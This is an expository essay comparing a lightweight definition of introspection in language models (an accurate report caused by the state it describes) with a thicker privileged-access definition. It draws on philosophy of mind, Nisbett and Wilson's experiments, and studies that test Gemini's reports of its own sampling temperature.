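# Lightweight and thicker definitions of introspection in AI systems, and what each lets a test show

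## Introspection in people and in language models

Introspection is the process by which a person learns about their own current or very recent mental states, such as being in pain or expecting rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets out the usual philosophical view that this process must give knowledge only of one's own mind. Someone who learns that they are angry by seeing their face in a mirror has not introspected, because they could learn that someone else is angry in the same way, by looking at that person's face. Philosophers agree on little beyond this. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some tie introspection closely to consciousness, while others call it an elaborate illusion. Researchers have now extended this dispute to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as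 ChatGPT and Claude.

Language models describe themselves fluently when asked, but whether a description counts as introspection depends on the definition. A lightweight definition requires an accurate report caused by the state it describes. A thicker one also requires that the model learn more than a third party could with the same effort. To apply either definition, we need some idea of what is inside a model to report on, and it helps to know what psychologists found when they checked people's reports about themselves.

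### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

The model runs a forward pass to produce each token. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer alters the lists, mixing in information from earlier positions in the text. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations, which many papers call hidden states. The model uses the top layer's list at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those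 probabilities and adds it to the text before the next pass.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. It holds the user's messages, any instructions from the developer, and everything the model has written so far, including the intermediate steps that newer "reasoning" models write out before they answer.

Earlier computation can affect a model's later self-reports through a route inside the network, because the pass that produces the fifty-first token can draw on activations from the first fifty positions. But those activations depend entirely on the weights and the text. Unless somebody has tampered with them, an outsider with a copy of the model and the same transcript can recompute them, even though they are hidden from the user. Nobody can do this with a human brain, so a model's internal states are private in a weaker sense than a person's.

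### Sampling temperature

One setting acts between the scores and the random draw. If the network gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. This is the softmax formula with every score divided by *T*. Suppose the text so far is "The elephant was" and only three words can follow, with scores of 2 for "grey", 1 for "large" and 0 for "purple".

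| Temperature | "grey" | "large" | "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

At temperatures close to zero, "grey", the most likely word, comes up practically every time. Raising the temperature evens out the odds, so "purple" comes up about once in sixty draws at 0.5 and about once in seven at 1.5.

The scores are the same in every row because the software applies temperature only after the network has computed them. The forward pass behind this word is therefore identical at 0.5 and at 1.5. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models to judge their own temperature, and they stress that a model has no direct access to the value and no training in detecting it. The setting can affect later computation only through the words the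 software has drawn, once those words are in the context window. An unlikely word such as "purple" is a clue to the temperature, but it is equally available to anyone reading the transcript.

### Reading and changing activations

Much of the experimental work relies on two tools. The first is the probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off a model's activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a typical case that uses short first-person sentences, each labeled for whether the act was wrong (such as telling a crying baby that one loves her, or that one hates her). The researcher runs the sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for wrong acts and low for the others. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but it does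 not show that the model uses the information or could put it into words.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept, with one number for each activation at a given layer. It is commonly computed by averaging the activations over texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations during the forward pass pushes the output toward the concept. Unlike changing the temperature, this alters the model's internal state, and the experimenter knows what has changed. That makes steering attractive for testing self-reports, because experimenters usually have no independent record of the state a report is supposed to describe.

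### Observing one's mind or inferring it

Philosophers have long disagreed about how people know their own states, and the same disagreement applies to machines. Some hold that people observe their minds through a kind of inner sense. David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain" that is quick, low-level and roughly continuous. The scan produces an awareness that is distinct from its target and caused by it, as when a pain causes someone to be aware of it. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later proposed a simple mechanism for beliefs and desires, a monitor that copies the content of the state, puts "I believe that" or "I desire that" in front, and stores the result as a new belief.

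Nichols and Stich argued that autistic people do badly on tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs yet describe their own mental states in autobiographies, while people with schizophrenia reason well about minds but sometimes fail to recognise their own actions as theirs. If this pattern holds up, monitoring oneself and theorising about minds are separate abilities. Sydney Shoemaker objected to the idea that introspection works like a detector. Any detector can fail, so if introspection were one, a rational person could be completely blind to their own beliefs and learn of them only by watching their own behaviour. Such a person's evidence would sometimes support saying "it's raining but I don't believe that it's raining", and Shoemaker argued that nobody who asserts this has a rational grasp of what belief is.

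Rival theories hold that people infer their own mental states. Alison Gopnik drew her evidence from child development. Children who have just been tricked cannot say what they had falsely believed until about the age at which they can attribute false beliefs to others. If they could observe their own beliefs directly, one would expect them to report their own false beliefs earlier than other people's. Gopnik suggested that adults feel they see their thoughts directly because practice hides the inference, just as a chess master feels that the strength of a move is visible. Peter Carruthers defends a version of this view for beliefs, desires and other attitudes. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he claims that people know their attitudes by turning their mindreading ability on themselves. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he attributes knowledge of one's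 own thoughts and other people's to a single mental faculty. He does allow that people can introspect inner speech and mental imagery.

Alex Byrne's transparency account also treats self-knowledge as a matter of inference, but this kind of inference would often go wrong if applied to other people. Byrne sets it out in Byrne and Boyle (2011), *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, starting from Gareth Evans's observation that someone asked whether they believe there will be a third world war considers the world, not their own mind. If they conclude that there will be a war, they infer that they believe so. The fact that *p* is no evidence that any particular person believes *p*, but Byrne replies that anyone who reasons from a premise already believes it, so the conclusion "I believe that *p*" is true even when *p* is false.

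Byrne also distinguishes *peculiar* from *privileged* access. People have peculiar access to their own states if they can learn about them in a way that they cannot use to learn about other people's. They have privileged access if their beliefs about their own states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. Neither entails the other. Work on AI systems mostly concerns privileged access, and the usual question is whether the system has a better way of learning about its own state than a third party does.

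Probably no single one of these accounts covers everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Gopnik allows for some direct access, and it is doubtful that anyone could defend complete parity between self and other. Still, researchers on language models have had to choose which family of accounts they mean. Comșa and Shanahan base their definition on the inferential family, while Singh and colleagues criticise claims of the inner-sense kind and consider the inferential kind easier to satisfy. Two teams can therefore agree on the facts about a model's behaviour and still disagree about whether it is introspecting.

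### What outside observers could guess

The best-known evidence for the inferential side in humans comes from psychology. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed several literatures and added small experiments on whether people can say what caused their judgments and behaviour. In one, 52 passersby in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked. In another, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then answered questions, such as naming a detergent. The pairs doubled the rate of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students hardly ever cited the pairs, and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

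Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for a cause judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, and do not consult any memory of the process. If so, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction in an experiment reported in the same paper.

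Subjects read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the subject expected to meet her. Subjects rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each detail had influenced each rating. The experimenters measured each detail's true effect by comparing the ratings of subjects who had seen it with those of subjects who had not. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence their liking for the person.

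| Judgment | Correlation of subjects' reports with true effects | Correlation of subjects' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

On the intelligence judgment, the subjects were very accurate, and the observers were just as accurate, at .98. On the other three judgments, the subjects' accuracy was near zero or worse, and the observers did about as badly.

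The intelligence result shows why a test of introspection needs observers for comparison. Subjects' self-reports correlated .94 with the true causes, but observers scored .98, so the subjects' accuracy gives no reason to suppose that they had looked inward at all. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should stop equating awareness with correct report and require a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers". Similar scores don't rule out introspection, however, because subjects might have looked inward while observers reasoned their way to the same correct answers. Shared mistakes are more informative: subjects and observers were wrong about liking in nearly the same pattern, so they very probably reached their answers in the same way.

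Nisbett and Wilson restricted their claim to the causes of judgments and behaviour. They allowed that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected subjects to be wrong. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review selective, argued that subjects may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to want, and objected to treating similarity between subjects and observers as evidence that subjects lack access. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data found signs of access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most psychologists and philosophers now accept the more modest view that people have less of an advantage over outsiders in explaining their own behaviour than they tend to think.

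### Confabulation in people and in models

A confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation of oneself that is not based on the actual cause. Some of the clearest cases come from Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right. The patient's hands picked out a chicken and a snow shovel. When asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

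Healthy people also confabulate reasons for their choices. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch only 28% of the time. One who had picked a dark-haired face gave the reason "because I love blondes". Johansson's team found no systematic difference in pauses, emotion, length or specific detail between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones.

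We can learn even less from the wording of a language model's self-report than from a person's. The model's training text is full of people describing their own minds, in diaries, interviews and novels, and a network that predicts such text well can produce more of it. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of the creative process, the account listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed that the author had "read the poem aloud several times", which the model had no means of doing. Mimicry alone is enough to explain the whole account, though a charitable reader might match some of the other steps to real events in the network, such as activations for elephant features.

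Language models closely resemble Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, who explained their own behavior using common theories about people. Those theories were sometimes right because the subjects were people. A model draws on much the same theories, but there is no particular reason why a good theory of how humans write poems should fit a language model. Even an accurate self-description may not come from introspection, because training text also includes explanations of how language models work. A model may correctly say that it processes tokens or has a sampling temperature simply because its training text said so. Comșa and Shanahan add that skill at simulating introspection does not rule out real introspection. However, evidence of real introspection has to come from something other than the text of the model's self-descriptions.

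## The lightweight definition: an accurate report caused by the state it describes

Comșa and Shanahan count a language model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They add that the report should draw on the model's internal activity at the time of the report, which excludes reports that only repeat facts the model learned about itself in training.

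They use "internal" to mean, broadly, hidden from the user. This includes activations and sampling temperature, even though temperature is a setting in the software around the network. They avoid the phrase "mental states" because people associate it with consciousness, and they don't want their definition of introspection to imply consciousness.

A report can be accurate without being caused by the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but the model produces it because of its training, not because it has inspected its own architecture. A report can also be caused by the state it describes and still be inaccurate. For example, a fuel gauge wired backwards responds to every change in the fuel level but is wrong nearly all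 the time.

Accuracy is fairly easy to check once somebody knows the true state, but causation is harder. Lindsey has a similar requirement, called grounding, which is the counterfactual that the description would change accordingly if the internal state were different. One answer from one model can't show this, however good the answer is. It is also unclear which causal routes should count. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that the definition is plausible only if the causal process is specified, because deviant routes from state to report are easy to imagine. Comșa and Shanahan rely on two worked cases, one they reject and one they accept, and offer no general rule.

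### A more liberal relative

Their approach is close to that of Kammerer and Frankish (2023), who propose in *What forms could introspective systems take?* that a system introspects when it represents its current mental states and can use that information for "online behavioural control", which means regulating what it is doing now. For instance, a person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can leave the room.

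Kammerer and Frankish made the definition liberal on purpose, because they want to map the forms introspection could take in animals, machines and even aliens, and they worry that a richer definition would build in human peculiarities. They don't require a first-person perspective, privacy or consciousness, and they accept a system that learns about itself by applying a general theory of minds to its own case. They offer this as a working definition, not as an analysis of the ordinary concept. It still excludes some self-knowledge. A scientist who works out their own mental states from brain scans or behavioural data is not introspecting, because with current technology the results would usually arrive too late to guide what the scientist is doing.

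Kammerer and Frankish's definition has no accuracy condition. They allow for introspective devices that radically mischaracterise the states they detect, and they think some of those mistakes could even be useful. Their definition also does not require a report, so an animal could qualify. However, it does require that the information be available for control, which Comșa and Shanahan do not ask for, and that the target be a mental state. Kammerer and Frankish use "mental" generously, but it is doubtful that sampling temperature qualifies. A model that correctly reports its temperature could therefore meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition but not Kammerer and Frankish's, which partly inspired it.

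Critics think the liberal definition covers too much. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, argues that it is too general to pick out a research programme. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, describes a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust to one another and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors, regulates and communicates its own states, but nobody would say it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can answer that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova replies that the mechanism could be identical in a system whose states were mental, so the definition has not identified anything special about introspection as a process. This reply seems right, but it matters less to someone designing a test than to someone hoping to learn about consciousness from the result.

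### The elephant poem

Comșa and Shanahan reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants. The account includes the false claim that Gemini read the poem aloud, but their main objection is that imitation of human writers explains the account far better than any causal process leading from Gemini's internal states to its words.

Further samples support this. In one, Gemini again reports reading the poem aloud several times. In another, it reports having revised the poem by substituting words like "massive" for "grand", although the word in the finished poem is "grand". All three poems open with nearly the same two lines, about gentle giants standing on the savanna, which is hard to reconcile with three separate rounds of brainstorming and revision.

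Some of the other claims are harder to dismiss. Gemini said that it chose a simple AABB rhyme scheme, and Comșa and Shanahan grant that the rhyme in the first two lines helped to cause the rhymes that followed. They did not examine the network's activations, so they judged these claims by which explanation is most plausible. A model may well settle on a rhyme before it writes the line, but its account would meet the lightweight definition only if the model mentioned the rhyme scheme *because* it had planned one. The transcript alone can't show this, since a model that had planned nothing could have written the same account. An experimenter would have to disrupt the planning and see whether the account changed.

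### The temperature guess

The second case uses sampling temperature because imitation cannot easily explain a correct report of it. Temperature has no close analogue in people, so a model has no human reports of it to copy. The user sets the temperature for each conversation, so the model cannot have learned the current value in training.

Comșa and Shanahan needed three attempts to find a prompt that worked. They first asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, but it usually denied having one and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. They then told the model that it had such a parameter and asked whether the value was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini correctly answered "relatively low" and said that its recent responses had been consistent and accurate, though the printed exchange contains no earlier responses. At 1.5, the same prompt produced a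 rambling answer and no correct estimate.

The third prompt gave the model some evidence to use. The model had to write a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph reflecting on whether the temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finally a one-word answer.

| Temperature | Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth." | LOW |
| 1.5 | "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents." | HIGH |

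In the first case, Gemini's reasoning was that the sentence was simple and factual. In the second, it was that the sentence used unconventional imagery. Comșa and Shanahan accept both reports as introspective.

In their account, the temperature affects the style of the sentence. The model then reasons about that style, presumably using what it learned in training about high- and low-temperature text, and its conclusion becomes the report.

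The first link in this chain is probabilistic, since sampling at high temperature can still produce a plain sentence. An appendix to the paper contains ten more answers at high temperature, and two of them end in LOW. In one, Gemini wrote that all montane African elephants prefer the grassland "ecobiome", called this short and simple, and concluded that its temperature was low. The reasoning was sensible, but the sentence happened to come out plain. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately included the two errors to illustrate the variety of responses, so the ten answers don't show an accuracy rate of 80%.

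The transcripts also leave some doubt about the later links. In one answer, the model writes an ordinary sentence about matriarchs leading their herds, then a reflection that turns into a long string of unrelated words before it reaches HIGH. If the model was responding to any evidence there, it was probably the reflection and not the sentence.

The verdict might not depend on evidence at all, because temperature acts on every word the model writes, including the verdict. Imagine a model that ignores its sentence and always gives LOW a score of 2 and HIGH a score of 0. By the softmax formula, it answers HIGH about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 21% of the time at 1.5. With equal numbers of trials at each setting, it is right about 60% of the time, which is better than chance. Its correct HIGH answers are accurate, and temperature helped to cause them, so the definition,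 read literally, seems to admit them even though they involve no reasoning. The definition needs to exclude this kind of deviant route. Comșa and Shanahan's description of the chain suggests requiring that the verdict depend on temperature through the sentence and the model's reasoning about it.

### Why they set the bar here

Traditional accounts of introspection give it two hallmarks, immediacy and privileged access. Immediacy means that nothing outside the mind comes between a person and their own states, whereas vision depends on the outside world and the sense of posture depends on the body. Comșa and Shanahan leave immediacy out because philosophers dispute whether human introspection has it. If people know their own minds partly by interpreting their own behaviour, as inferential accounts hold, it would be odd to disqualify a language model for doing the same. Comșa and Shanahan take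 no side on how human introspection works, and they do not rule out more direct mechanisms in language models.

Comșa and Shanahan also want a mechanism that people can inspect. Ethan Perez and Robert Long have suggested training models to answer checkable questions about themselves, hoping that a general capacity for introspection would emerge and carry over to questions about consciousness or preferences. Comșa and Shanahan worry that this might produce evidence of a "mysterious" faculty without a way to identify the causal connections behind any particular report. In the temperature case, by contrast, the intermediate steps are written out in the text.

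The approach could extend to other states. A model could gauge its own uncertainty by answering a question several times out of the user's sight and measuring how much the answers agree. The report "I am not sure" would then have a clear causal history. Comșa and Shanahan think developers should encourage such abilities because they would make models more transparent to users. They also compare the hidden reasoning of newer models to the inner monologue people describe when they reflect on themselves. Hiding the text from the user does not change the causal structure, because the model still reads words and draws a conclusion from them.

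### What they concede

The two cases are illustrations. Comșa and Shanahan say that their aims are conceptual, that the model's judgments are not always correct, and that measuring its accuracy would take a more rigorous study. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) have since run a controlled version in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, and the models did poorly.

Comșa and Shanahan also point out that it can be unclear who is introspecting. A model starts afresh at each turn of a conversation, with the history in its context window. An experimenter could therefore hand one model's conversation to another, and the second would carry on as if it had written the first one's words. To avoid this problem, they ask for the sentence and the verdict in a single response, which they treat as the work of a single entity.

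This helps with continuity, but an outsider can still read the sentence. Zakharova compares the task to asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge, from the text alone, whether they felt anxious or confident while writing it. They might well be right, and anxiety might well have made the paragraph incoherent, but they would have reached the same conclusion about a stranger's paragraph. Song and colleagues make a similar objection with a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer. Comșa and Shanahan can consistently accept the comparison, because on their definition it does not matter whether someone else could draw the same conclusion. Zakharova also argues, citing Kammerer and Frankish's scientist, that inference from past behaviour does not count as introspection even on the liberal view. This is less convincing, because Kammerer and Frankish exclude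 the scientist on the grounds that the information comes too late to be useful, whereas a model can read its own last sentence at once. They also explicitly include systems that infer their own states from their behaviour.

### What a lightweight test must contain

The experimenter needs to know the true state independently of the report. In the temperature case this is trivial, because the experimenter chose the number. In the poem case there was no record of the creative process to compare with Gemini's account, so there was no way to score most of its claims.

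The test also has to vary the state, here the temperature, while keeping the prompt the same. Gemini correctly answered "relatively low" on the second prompt, but a model that always gave this answer would also be right at 0.5, and only trials at 1.5 would reveal the error. The experimenter should assign the settings at random and run enough trials at each to compare how often the model says HIGH. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, temperature is affecting the answer.

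That comparison does not show *how* temperature affects the verdict, as the model that ignores its own sentence illustrates. One remedy is to generate the sentence at the test temperature and everything after it at a fixed temperature, then ask about the temperature used for the sentence. Another is to swap the sentence before the model starts to reflect, for example by replacing one written at 1.5 with one written at 0.5. If the verdict switches from HIGH to LOW, the model is judging by the sentence, as Comșa and Shanahan suppose.

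Temperature is unusually convenient because the experimenter can set it directly. Most other states can only be changed by doing something else to the model, which can also affect the report by a separate path. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose a researcher trains a model to take risky gambles, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The description may depend on the new tendency, or the training examples may have separately taught the model to gamble and to call itself a gambler. In the second case, the report is accurate but doesn't meet the lightweight definition, because it was caused by the training and not by the tendency.

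A lightweight test does not need an outside observer. If a second model read the same elephant sentences and guessed the temperature equally well, the first model would still pass. Nisbett and Wilson would not have accepted this. In their job-applicant study, the subjects' accurate reports about intelligence did not count as evidence of introspection because observers did just as well. Under the lightweight definition, the researcher would ignore the observers' score and ask whether the subjects' reports depended on what had actually influenced them. A lightweight test may also let the model write out its evidence in full before it answers.

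### Why accuracy alone falls short

In practice, people often check only accuracy. They ask a model about itself and treat a high score as a sign of introspection. But a correct answer may come from general knowledge. Morris and Plunkett give the example of a person who has read *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. That person may correctly guess that they are using the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) because they know that most people do, not because they noticed themselves using it.

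A model's report that it knows something may be accurate without being caused by that knowledge. Lindsey describes earlier research in which the mechanism a model used to judge whether it knew of a person or thing appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about them. If so, a model might say "I know who that is" because the name is familiar, and usually be right, even though its answer doesn't depend on whether it can retrieve any facts. Counting correct answers would not reveal this. A researcher would need to find or create cases in which the name is familiar but the facts are missing.

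Self-prediction, in which a model forecasts some property of its own output, has the same weakness. A model that predicts it will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is probably right, but anyone who knows the capital and assumes the model does too would make the same prediction. Lindsey prefers to call this ability self-modeling and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. Comșa and Shanahan's wording is broader, since it covers mechanisms as well as states, and a disposition to answer in a certain way might count as a mechanism. To show that a self-prediction meets this definition, though, a researcher would have to change the disposition, for example by altering the model so that it answers "Rome", and find that the prediction changes as a result.

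## The thicker definition: knowing more than a third party could learn as cheaply

A patient with a fever reads a thermometer and says "I have a fever". The report is accurate, and the fever caused it by way of the thermometer, so it meets both conditions of the lightweight definition. But a nurse reading the same thermometer would learn the same thing just as easily, and reading a thermometer isn't introspection for either of them. The thicker definition of Song and colleagues excludes such cases by also requiring that a system learn about its own state better than an outsider could with the same effort.

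Feeling feverish, by contrast, gives the patient an advantage that comes from being the one with the fever. A patient who wakes up hot and shivering knows straight away that something is wrong, while a nurse without instruments has to look for sweat or flushed skin and will sometimes misjudge.

### The wording, clause by clause

Song and colleagues define introspection in AI as "any process which yields information about internal states" more reliably than a process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party. Their abstract kept the same wording from August 2025 to its listing for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Lindsey quotes a fuller version, which describes the third party as "without special knowledge of the situation". It also compares the system's process with "any" such rival, whereas the abstract compares it with "one". The fuller version is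 better because almost any process is more reliable than some rival that uses little computation, such as tossing a coin.

Reliability is a property of a process rather than of a single answer, so a test needs a specified range of cases. The requirement is also purely comparative, so a model that is right 55% of the time passes if the best outsider is right 50% of the time. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects fail even on intelligence, where their reports were very accurate, because the observers did at least as well.

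Computational cost is the amount of calculation a process needs. Limiting the third party's computational cost matters more for machines than for people. Without the limit, no model could ever have privileged access, because an outsider with the weights, the transcript and enough computing power could learn practically everything about the model's internal states.

The phrase about special knowledge excludes people who already have the answer from counting as third parties. For example, a developer who has just set a model's sampling temperature to 1.5 knows the value with certainty and without any computation, so no self-report could do better. It is hard to say who else the phrase excludes. A researcher who has spent a month training a probe on the model has some kind of special knowledge, and perhaps anyone with the weights does too.

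A tester must also specify which information the model is being tested on. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who wrote the thicker definition with two others, studied models into which they had injected concepts. They found that the models could often detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify what. Such a model might do better than outsiders at detecting an injection but no better at identifying whether the concept was bread.

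### The definition as an inequality

Let *m* be the process that produces the self-report, and let *Q* be the set of processes available to the third party. Write *R* for the reliability of a process and *C* for its cost. The self-report is introspective if

*R*(*m*) > max *R*(*q*), over all *q* in *Q* with *C*(*q*) ≤ *C*(*m*)

In words, the self-report has to beat the best outside process that costs no more than it does. A tie is a failure.

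Giving the third party more access adds processes to *Q*. This can raise the right-hand side but never lower it, so it can turn a pass into a fail but not the reverse.

The amount of computation a model uses to report on itself also sets the limit for the third party. If the model writes ten pages of reasoning before it reports, the third party may use ten pages' worth of computation too. More reasoning can therefore improve a model's self-report but cause it to fail the definition, if the extra computation helps the third party more.

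A model can satisfy the inequality without looking inward. Byrne's notion of privileged access, described earlier, compares a person's knowledge of their own mind with the same person's knowledge of other minds, whereas Song and colleagues compare two parties' knowledge of one system. A model that is very good at interpreting text might judge its own writing better than a weaker observer does, and might judge a stranger's writing just as well. Matching the amount of computation does not remove this problem, because two models that need the same computation per word can differ greatly in skill. Strictly, *Q* contains the most skilled process available for that amount of computation, but a real experiment may not include it.

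### Choosing the third party

The least demanding comparison is with an observer who reads only the conversation, roughly like an ordinary user or the nurse without instruments. Lindsey used a similar standard when testing whether models notice injected concepts. A response counted only if the model said it had detected something *before* it mentioned the concept, because once the concept appeared, a reader could have worked out the answer from the text. Lindsey finds Song and colleagues' definition "more compelling" than the lightweight one and says it fits this rule.

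Lederman and Mahowald describe Lindsey's result as a demonstration of privileged access. They seem to assume a third party who sees only text. The description makes less sense if the third party can inspect activations, because a researcher with that access could probably spot the injected vector more reliably than the model does.

"Only the text" is ambiguous because some models write reasoning that the developer hides from the user. A model that can read its hidden reasoning can easily report what it was considering better than the user can, but a developer with the full log can do as well as the model. To exclude this advantage, a test designer should show the observer everything the model wrote, including any hidden reasoning.

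Another language model, given the same text, is a stronger observer than a casual human reader because it can pick up subtle evidence. *Me, Myself, and π* makes this comparison and reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models predict it. But two models are often so alike that the comparison reveals little. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict the correctness of its answers better than a peer's activations do. Models tend to get the same questions right, which can hide a real advantage. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations were the better predictor in factual tasks but not in mathematical reasoning. These results concern what the activations contain, and a model may be unable to report all of it, but they suggest choosing test cases where the two models differ.

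An observer can also learn from the system's past behaviour, as a spouse who has seen a patient through many illnesses may recognise a fever by sight. This matters most for self-reports about habits. In the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one commenter distinguishes noticing "I feel a headache starting" from knowing that one tends to be shy among new people. Another model with the same record of behaviour could learn about a habit like shyness, so a model may have no privileged access to its own habits. The commenter is more interested in reports like the headache one, or in habits that an outsider could learn only from large, varied datasets that are hard to build.

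A fresh copy of the same model has the same skills as the original, which makes it a very good control. The experimenter shows the copy the transcript as somebody else's work and asks it the same question. If the copy does as well, the original needed only the text and the weights to answer. But it is debatable whether a copy counts as a third party. For ordinary states, the copy can recompute more or less whatever the original computed, so if copies count, almost no ordinary state can pass the test. Only states that do not follow from the text and the weights, such as an injected concept, could still pass. If copies do not count, a model may pass because of advantages that every copy of it shares.

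A related difficulty is that a third party can ask the system. A nurse can learn that a patient feels hot by asking, and a third party can learn a model's self-report by prompting for it, which takes no more computation than the report itself. If asking were one of the processes in *Q*, a third party could always match the self-report, and nothing would count as introspection. The definition must therefore exclude testimony from the system, although its wording does not include this exclusion.

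A probe on the model's activations is usually the hardest third-party method to outperform. Once someone has trained the probe and recorded the activations, running a simple one takes only a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers, while a large model's forward pass takes billions of operations. To outperform the probe, the model would have to describe its activations more accurately than a direct measurement does. The nearest equivalent in people is a brain scan, which is slow, expensive and still fairly crude.

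### One self-report, six observers

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 1,000 quiz questions. The internal state is whether the model gave its answer a probability above 0.8, which the user cannot see. The experimenter picks the questions so that half the answers are above this level. After each answer the model outputs "confident" or "not confident", and this report matches the internal state 84% of the time. Producing the report takes 100 units of computation. The computation figures below leave out training.

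| Observer | Cost per question | Accuracy | Self-report's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model reading the question and answer | 20 | 68% | Passes |
| Different model of the same size, same text | 100 | 75% | Passes |
| Model four times as large, same text | 400 | 88% | Passes, because the observer is over budget |
| Small model trained on 10,000 past answers and their probabilities | 20 | 86% | Fails |
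| Fresh copy of the model, same text | 100 | 84% | Fails, as a tie |
| Probe on recorded activations | Under 1 | 93% | Fails |

A researcher who ran only the first two comparisons would conclude that the model introspects. Another researcher could add a comparison with a fresh copy, using the same 1,000 self-reports, and conclude that it does not, even though the two agree about what the model did. The claim "the model has privileged access" is therefore incomplete unless it names the comparison. A more careful claim would be "more reliable than a different model of the same size reading the same text". The size of the test also matters, because with only 1,000 questions, a two-point gap like the one in the fourth row could easily be chance.

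The third row shows how the model's own compute use affects the result. Suppose the model reasons at length before each verdict, which raises its accuracy to 87% and its compute to 400. The larger model is now within the compute limit, and its 88% accuracy beats the self-report. Against the first three observers in the table, the model therefore fails the test it passed when it answered quickly, even though its answers are now more accurate.

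### Rival wordings

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) try to capture the same idea without comparing the resources that the model and a third party need. They say a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if it can access the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. Their everyday example is hunger, which people can know without watching their own behaviour, while others must rely on facial expressions, what the person says, or physiological measurements.

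This definition specifies the third party, but perhaps makes the test too easy for the model. Aoki and colleagues allow a human observer to take physiological measurements, but their text-only observer of a language model has no probe, which would be the closest equivalent. In one respect, though, their standard is stricter than Song and colleagues', because it is absolute. If the model is right 95% of the time and an observer 80%, the model has a clear advantage over the observer, but the quantity is not strictly privileged if 80% counts as reliable recovery.

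Their definition leads to experiments that keep the text fixed. Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one sentence for up to 50 turns. After each turn, they used a probe to compute a score from the model's activations and showed the model only that score, with the instruction to make it as high as possible. An outsider sees the same sentence each time with a number after it, and can't tell what the number measures. The experiment tested whether models could control an internal state, rather than report it, and they showed no reliable control. But the same idea works for self-reports, since an observer can't infer the answer from text that never changes.

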